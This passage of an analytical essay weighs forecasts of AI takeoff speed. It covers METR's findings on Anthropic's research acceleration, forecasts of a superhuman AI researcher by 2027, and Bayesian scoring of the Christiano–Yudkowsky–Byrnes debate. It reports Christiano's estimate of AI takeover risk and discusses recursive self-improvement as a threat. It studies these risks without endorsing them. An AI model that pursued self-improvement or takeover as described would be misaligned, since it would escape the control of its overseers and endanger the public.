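Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic's researchers ran more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training*, but not in the computing power used to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, software progress depends on both labour, *L*, and research computing power, *C*:

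software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If *C* is twice its usual level, software improves 2^0.45 (about 1.37) times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that overall progress would then be 1.24 times as fast, without any contribution from AI. A company would have good reason to double *C*, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more computing power to test them.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, assuming that research computing power grew in proportion to the help from AI. The exponents give roughly the same result. If *L* and *C* rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up in software. METR had already attributed about a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI, so AI's share is 55% of the remaining four fifths, or 44%.

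It is unknown whether Anthropic's research computing power grew faster than usual. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is very fast growth, but spending also grew fast before the acceleration. The total includes computing power for customers, so it doesn't show how much researchers received. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate their computing power, among other measures, and this data would help to test the explanation.

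AI could also have caused the extra experiments indirectly, if Anthropic paid for them because AI had made its researchers more productive. The distinction still matters for forecasts because an AI that speeds up research can help build a better AI that speeds it up more, whereas more experiments need chips, which someone has to manufacture or take from another use.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many people had stopped counting among the leaders. Its newest models do very well on benchmarks, yet its published data on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If better internal AI were decisive, DeepMind should have found it hard to catch up. This is weak evidence at most, because we can't tell from the public models how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased ones are.

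### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the 1.74 (2^0.8) that results from attributing 80% of a doubling to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

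Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a company would have a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Several methods gave similar dates.

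| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

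Most of these methods use data from a single company, and two rely on what staff say about their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, also uses that company's data. It projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

The February 2027 date comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and a measurement then suggests it happened, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a report like METR's is five times as likely when the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as when it is lower. Someone who fully trusted the original model would then raise their probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues trusted METR more than their model,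 which is defensible because they built the model with much less information. But they could not confidently explain why it had failed, so its predictions about the following years also deserve less trust. When they also required the simulations to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

The group's estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 depends on a further step, from automated research to superintelligence. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so, as Tadepalli objects, its findings shouldn't change anyone's view of whether AI will stall for lack of data from other fields.

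Ege Erdil, who has worked at Epoch AI, has long made the related argument that AI progress depends on computing power and data as well as researchers, so automating the researchers would leave the other inputs scarce. He also expects most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work rather than research. He still gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is high for a sceptic and shows that much of the remaining disagreement is about degree.

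### What Christiano now expects

Christiano's warning came eleven days after METR published its findings. He estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He also told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

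In the remarks Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly automates its own development and so rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour that goes into AI research. He considered it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government was three, six or twelve months away. He also saw very little chance that the world would make the transition "in a way that looks smooth", by which he meant how society would experience it. He did not predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

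This matters because Christiano wrote the best-known case against a sudden takeoff. He now takes seriously a rapid intelligence explosion that begins while the economy still looks fairly normal, which his 2018 essay treated as unlikely. He has not adopted Yudkowsky's theory, however. He already gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three in 2021, and Mowshowitz finds Christiano's current view close to the one he might have held in 2016, apart from the dates. One in three also leaves superintelligence within a year less likely than not.

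### The economy so far

Christiano's economic test can show how far that scenario departs from the gradualist view. In a slow takeoff, the world economy must first double over four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the present rate. The next table shows how fast the economy would have to grow after 2026 to pass the test, assuming growth of 3% a year through 2026.

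| First one-year doubling begins | Years left to speed up | Growth needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 2027 | 83% |
| Start of 2029 | 2027–2028 | 37% |
| Start of 2030 | 2027–2029 | 25% |
| Start of 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% |

If superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and output doubles during 2028, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test. For it to count as slow, the world economy would have to grow by 83% in 2027.

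Superintelligence might not double output so soon, because regulation, construction times or a deliberate slowdown could spread its effects over many years. Output might then double in four years before it ever doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow even though superintelligence came first. The gradualists would be right by this test, although they expected the economic change to come from weaker AI.

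AI has so far had only a small effect on output. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Even the larger figure is a one-time increase in the level of output, and an economy growing at 19% a year would add that much in less than two weeks.

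AI companies' revenue is also small compared with the world economy, but it has grown much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than 0.1% of world output. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total.

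These rates are all above the threefold growth that roughly separates a slow takeoff from a fast one when AI can fully replace human workers. In the following example, human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at 0.1 and grows fivefold every year.

| Year | AI output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 62.5 | 44% |
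| 5 | 312.5 | 154% |

In the example, AI output grows at a constant rate. Its effect on the economy is hard to see for two years, and total output rises by only 62% in the first four years before more than doubling in the fifth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although no AI in the example is a sudden leap beyond the one before. AI would therefore have a small effect on today's economy whether these are the early years of such a path or AI never becomes very important.

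Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's output. Todd notes that competition from free models probably keeps prices below the value customers receive, but some of that revenue replaces spending on other software and adds nothing to output. The example also requires five more years of fivefold growth, and new industries usually slow down long before they rival the rest of the economy.

Revenue growth already shows signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after about 144% in the second, according to its securities filing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Patel asked Christiano why revenue was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Part of the answer may be that customers cannot buy the unreleased models METR included, and that gains on well-specified tasks carry over only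 partly to ordinary work.

Growth of 47% a quarter still multiplies revenue by 4.7 in a year. If Anthropic kept growing at that pace from the $65 billion rate it had reached by September, and OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, their combined revenue would roughly triple in a year. In the simple model, a tripling is almost exactly the boundary between a slow takeoff and a fast one, so a modest change in either company's growth could move the trend to either side.

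## Whether one model can claim both results

A single model can allow for early, gradual progress followed by a jump without contradicting itself, as the threshold model does. But fitting the observations doesn't by itself support a model, because a model that allows everything fits whatever happens. An observation supports a model only if the model's likelihood, the probability it gave that observation beforehand, is higher than that of rival models.

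Christiano pressed this point in 2021. He said that if he and Yudkowsky turned out to agree about the near future, then in five years (now past) Yudkowsky shouldn't say "and see how much the world looked like I said?"

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that in 2021 the supporters of three models each gave two probabilities. One was for *early arrival*, meaning AI as capable as today's by the end of 2026. The other was for *smoothness*, meaning that until then no single advance would put a broad measure of capability more than ten years ahead of its trend, the size of jump Davidson called substantial. Both then happened. The numbers are made up and treat early arrival and smoothness as independent within each model, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of both.

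| Model | Early arrival | Smoothness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Gradualist with late dates | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Computing trends | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

In the strong fast-takeoff model, AI stays weak until a sudden jump. Progress coming sooner than expected favours this model over the gradualist model by 2 to 1, but the smoothness of that progress favours the gradualist model by 9 to 1. Together, the two results favour the gradualist model by 4.5 to 1.

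What someone should conclude from that ratio depends on how likely they thought a fast takeoff was beforehand. Someone choosing between these two models who began 80% confident in a fast takeoff would end at 47%, while someone who began at 15% would end at about 4%. Christiano apparently once gave 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. A person can therefore take all the evidence into account and still think a fast takeoff quite likely, but it would be a mistake to count the 2 to 1 ratio without the 9 to 1 ratio.

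The model based on computing trends has a likelihood of 0.48, which is 12 times that of the fast-takeoff model and 2.7 times that of the gradualist model. It resembles the reasoning of Moravec and Legg. Because it does not specify how long takeoff would last, adding a sudden or slow takeoff to the end of it would not change its likelihood.

A model that follows computing trends and ends in a jump can therefore account for both results. Kokotajlo and his colleagues hold a similar view. But the model's success so far comes from extrapolating the trends, and a gradualist who had done the same would have predicted the results equally well. The evidence so far doesn't favour the jump over a slow ending.

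### Changing the numbers

Other people would choose other probabilities, and some choices reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Fast takeoff | Gradualist | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.18 | Gradualist, 4.5 to 1 |
| Fast-takeoff model was certain of early arrival | 0.10 | 0.18 | Gradualist, 1.8 to 1 |
| Fast-takeoff model gave smoothness 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Gradualist, 1.5 to 1 |
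| Fast-takeoff model gave smoothness 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Fast takeoff, 1.3 to 1 |
| Gradualist gave early arrival 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.018 | Fast takeoff, 2.2 to 1 |

The strong model would still be behind even if its supporters had been certain that AI would come early. To catch up, they would need to have given smoothness a probability of at least 0.45, or to be compared with a gradualist who gave early arrival a probability of less than about 0.044.

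Early arrival and gradual progress are probably not independent. In the strong fast-takeoff model, AI as capable as today's would most likely have come from a sudden jump in capability, so an early arrival makes gradual progress less likely. In a gradualist model, useful weak AI speeds up research, so progress may also come sooner when it is more gradual. But a gradualist who expected AI to arrive late might take an early arrival as a sign that somebody had made a breakthrough.

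Even with this, the fast-takeoff model can at best tie with the gradualist model on the original numbers. The probability of both events can't be higher than that of the less likely one, so for the fast-takeoff model it is at most 0.1. The gradualist model assigns 0.2 to early arrival and only 0.1 to a history with a jump. Even if every history with a jump were an early one, 0.1 would remain for histories that are early and smooth.

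The choice of measure matters more. Measured by the number of famous open problems solved, mathematics jumped by more than ten years in 2026. If that were the right measure of AI progress, the jump would have had a probability of 0.9 under the fast-takeoff model and 0.1 under the gradualist one, and the evidence would favour fast takeoff by 18 to 1. But nobody in the debate had named this measure in advance. If there are 20 reasonable measures, each with an independent 5% chance of jumping that far, the chance that at least one does is 64%, so finding one afterwards isn't very impressive.

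### The cost of leaving everything open

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the future of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected it to become steadily more useful. He thought that someone whose forecast amounted to "who knows, could be anything" ought to be surprised each time the outcome was boring.

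He was right, because probabilities have to add up to one. If Yudkowsky gave a one-third probability to each of stagnation, steady growth and a leap, while Christiano gave steady growth 80%, then observing steady growth would favour Christiano by 2.4 to 1. Three independent cases like this would favour him by about 14 to 1. This is easy to miss after the fact, since neither man had ruled out what happened.

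The same reasoning applies to explanations that people adopt later. Suppose that before 2022 a fast-takeoff writer gave one chance in four to the threshold version and three in four to the strong version. If smoothness had a probability of 0.9 in the threshold version and 0.1 in the strong one, the writer's overall probability for it was:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

After smooth progress, the writer should give the threshold version 75% of whatever confidence remains in a fast takeoff, so moving to that version is a correct response to the evidence. But the writer had given smooth progress a probability of 0.3, while the gradualist had given it 0.9, so the same evidence shifts the odds between their views by a factor of 3 in the gradualist's favor. Someone who talks as if they had held only the threshold version all along leaves out that shift.

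Yudkowsky described a threshold in 2008 and 2013, but only as one possibility, so he deserves more credit than someone who thought of it after ChatGPT and less than someone who had firmly predicted it.

### Christiano and Byrnes on weaker AI

Christiano returned to the subject in 2023 in *paulfchristiano's Shortform* on LessWrong, complaining that fast-takeoff proponents, and Yudkowsky in particular, weren't acknowledging evidence against their view. He proposed to compare the two views by how much general AI systems would earn each year before AI became powerful enough to double world output annually. He expected tens of trillions of dollars under slow takeoff and less under fast takeoff, where he guessed at a range from $10 million, for something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

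That range covers six factors of ten. Christiano gave each the same probability and estimated that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which meant they had passed two of the six without an explosion. This outcome had a probability of only two thirds under the fast-takeoff view but was practically certain under the slow-takeoff view, so the evidence favoured slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. He calculated that the factor would rise to 3 at $100 billion, because the chance of getting that far without an explosion was only one third under the fast-takeoff view. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July 2026.

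Byrnes replied that this procedure was not valid. In his view, language models aren't early versions of the AI that will take off, so his belief in a fast takeoff has no bearing on how much they will earn. He compared that belief to the law of conservation of energy, which implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He said it would be absurd to treat the law as making a vague prediction, spread evenly from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, and then count that vagueness against the law when somebody measures the half-life. To forecast the revenue of language models, he would look at what they can do and how big the markets are. If the revenue turned out high, he wouldn't think less of fast takeoff, "any more than I think less of plate tectonics".

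Byrnes was right about the method. If a hypothesis has no bearing on a question, the answer is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, not 3/2.

But Christiano had a good answer, which was that a belief about takeoff speed does affect what to expect from weaker AI. If weaker systems transform the world before the strongest AI exists, that is a slow takeoff. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore predicting that weaker systems won't get that far, and has to decide which stages of their revenue growth are unlikely. Christiano allowed that all of the improbability might lie in the growth from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, in which case the revenue so far would be no evidence at all. He also described a version of the fast-takeoff view that would avoid the problem, in which the strongest AI comes so soon that weaker AI has no time to earn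 much.

Byrnes conceded the point about transformation and suggested instead that language models might become about as important as the internet or the car and then level off, without changing what people should expect from later AI. Christiano asked how likely Byrnes thought each possible ceiling was, and what principle would allow AI to earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Byrnes did not name a ceiling, but he answered that a low one had never been plausible. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, he said, and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s, so a billion dollars of revenue had been a safe prediction on any view.

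How strongly the revenue counts against fast takeoff depends on which of these points one accepts. In each row of the next table, every factor of ten within the range is equally likely.

| Revenue at which a fast takeoff could begin | Factor for slow takeoff at $1 billion | Factor at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 |
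| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 |

Even if we accept Byrnes's point about translation (third row), the growth since 2023 favours slow takeoff by 2 to 1. That growth counts against a fast-takeoff proponent unless they expected weaker AI to earn at least $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky gave little sign of expecting that, and in 2021 he called GPT-3 a technology with few applications.

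Byrnes accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that everyone who hadn't expected language models to be so capable, himself included, should change their mind somewhat. Once he had done that, he saw nothing more to learn from the models' revenue. This is a fair warning against counting the same evidence twice, since the models earn money because they are capable.

Another participant in paulfchristiano's thread asked why Christiano gave this evidence so much weight. The participant suggested that Yudkowsky might divide thinking into a weak kind and a strong kind that generalises. He would then have learned from language models that the weak kind is worth more than he thought, but nothing about whether the division is real. Even if the evidence amounted to a factor of four, he could accept all of it and still consider a fast takeoff most likely.

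Christiano answered that in messy subjects a factor of two is about as much evidence as one usually gets. Ten factors of two take a person from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. He also asked which tasks the weak kind of thinking could never do. Without such a list, he thought, people could deny that each new ability was real thinking "up through the end of days, if you are shameless enough".

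He pointed out an odd feature of his method, that each year without an explosion counts slightly against a fast takeoff, while nothing that happens before the explosion can count in its favour. He compared this to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any time between 0 and 1. Bob's view can only become less likely while the world goes on. At time 0.5 the evidence is 2 to 1 against him, and at time 0.9 it is 10 to 1.

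That is fair to Bob, because Alice is wrong if the world ends at time 0.95. By the same measure, an explosion that began today, with AI earning around $100 billion a year, would be a fast takeoff, and it alone would outweigh all the small losses. If revenue triples every year, it will not reach $10 trillion until the second half of 2030. An explosion before then would count against Christiano, however gradual the preceding years had been.

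One reader noticed that the years without a fast takeoff also support the view that human-level AI is impossible. This is true, but what language models have learned to do is much stronger evidence against that view.

### Testing each version

The example shows that the strong version loses, but Yudkowsky did not hold it in its purest form. In 2021, Christiano asked him whether it would be surprising if AI were a big deal in ten years without being generally intelligent. Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising", and mentioned a much better Codex as one thing people might see by then. A probability of 0.1 for smoothness is probably too low for someone who said that, and 0.3 may be closer.

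Yudkowsky was firmer about investment and revenue. Christiano described a world in which AI attracted trillions of dollars of investment, and probably earned trillions, before the strongest systems arrived. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. So, unlike Byrnes, he accepted that his view had consequences for weaker AI. AI revenue of $100 billion doesn't contradict his view yet, but it is much closer to Christiano's description than revenue was in 2021.

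If defenders of the threshold version say they never made any prediction about AI below the threshold, then the steady improvement of language models isn't evidence against them. But the speed of that improvement isn't evidence for them either, because all of it took place below the threshold. Both observations have a likelihood ratio of 1. One participant in the 2023 discussion accepted half of this, writing that the speed of progress after the threshold can't be observed before it. If so, the arrival of ChatGPT isn't evidence for or against the theory.

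A defender could reply that some of the same people also believed AI would come soon. They deserve credit for that, but being right about early AI supports their belief in an abrupt takeoff only if the two beliefs share a premise. Otherwise, it supports only whatever led them to expect early AI. In Byrnes's analogy, a physicist who correctly predicts the half-life of tritium has confirmed some nuclear physics, but not the conservation of energy.

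The predictions of early AI and abrupt progress might share the premise that intelligence has a simple core. If it does, somebody could find it soon, and progress could be abrupt once they do. But this premise makes more likely a particular kind of early AI, in which a new idea matters more than large amounts of data and computing power. Language models relied on large amounts of both, so their early arrival does little to support the premise.

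Byrnes's own version, in which a different design brings the jump, gets the least support from the early arrival of language models. By his own account, they aren't the AI he expects, and his dates for that AI remain untested. In 2023 he expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, and thought they could not keep inventing new concepts and building on them without going badly wrong, though he added that he could be totally mistaken. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that he was too pessimistic, at least about work that a computer can check.

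This version also starts from a low base rate. In his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes admits that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo bat", a new shape of baseball bat from 2025, show that an obvious improvement can go unnoticed for decades. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases, so these examples are weak evidence that AI companies have overlooked something.

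In the remaining version, progress follows computing trends until research is automated, then jumps. This version fits both results well, and its supporters published figures in advance. The only new support for the jump is the early signs of acceleration at Anthropic, which are also consistent with a gradualist model.

### Speed against sceptics, shape against gradualists

The best defence of the fast-takeoff writers is that they were making two separate arguments. They told sceptics that powerful AI was possible and might come within a few decades, and they told gradualists that the last stage of its development would be abrupt. On this account, they have won the first argument and the second isn't over.

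Yudkowsky has made a claim of this kind. He said in 2021 that he had done better than Hanson in their debate. He also said that his early judgement of AI's importance had held up better than that of most early effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The second claim deserves to be taken seriously, given how many academics ridiculed the subject at the time.

The example supports him here. Suppose a sceptic gave early arrival a probability of 0.02 and smoothness 0.9, for a product of 0.018. Even with its mistake about smoothness fully counted, the strong fast-takeoff model's figure is 0.04, about 2.2 times as high.

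The defence fails if it compares the model with a different rival on each question. A model has one likelihood for everything that happened, and that same likelihood must be used in every comparison. The late-dated gradualist also beats the sceptic on speed, by 10 to 1, and it beats the strong fast-takeoff model too. Showing that the sceptics were wrong therefore doesn't show which of their critics was right.

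Gradualists should have to meet the same standard, and those who predicted late dates don't meet it very well. In 2021 Christiano listed the subjects on which he expected to make better forecasts than Yudkowsky, and he included timelines because he thought Yudkowsky's were generally too short. By 2023 he was no longer sure that their timelines differed much. He also guessed that the value of Codex might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that comes to $320 million in 2026. That would be right only if AI coding made up less than a third of one percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, which is hard to believe.

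His prediction two years later was better. He wrote that general AI systems were on track to reach $10 billion in revenue within two or three years, "if not faster". At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning about $30 billion a year. He was right about the direction and the steady growth but underestimated the pace.

A gradualist who now says that progress was gradual, as predicted, is therefore also leaving out the dates. In the example, the dates favor the model based on computing trends over the gradualist's by 3 to 1, while smoothness favors the gradualist's by only 1.1 to 1. Christiano deserves credit for his claim about the shape of progress because he made it clearly and early and kept offering to bet on it, but his dates need a separate score.

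Some gradualists lose more credit for their dates than they gain for predicting gradual progress. Hanson expected uploaded brains to come before any other human-like AI, which suggests he would have given AI like today's a very low probability by 2026. If that probability was below about 4%, he did worse than the strong fast-takeoff model, even though progress was as gradual as he expected. Yudkowsky could then claim to have done better than Hanson, but that wouldn't show he did better than Christiano.
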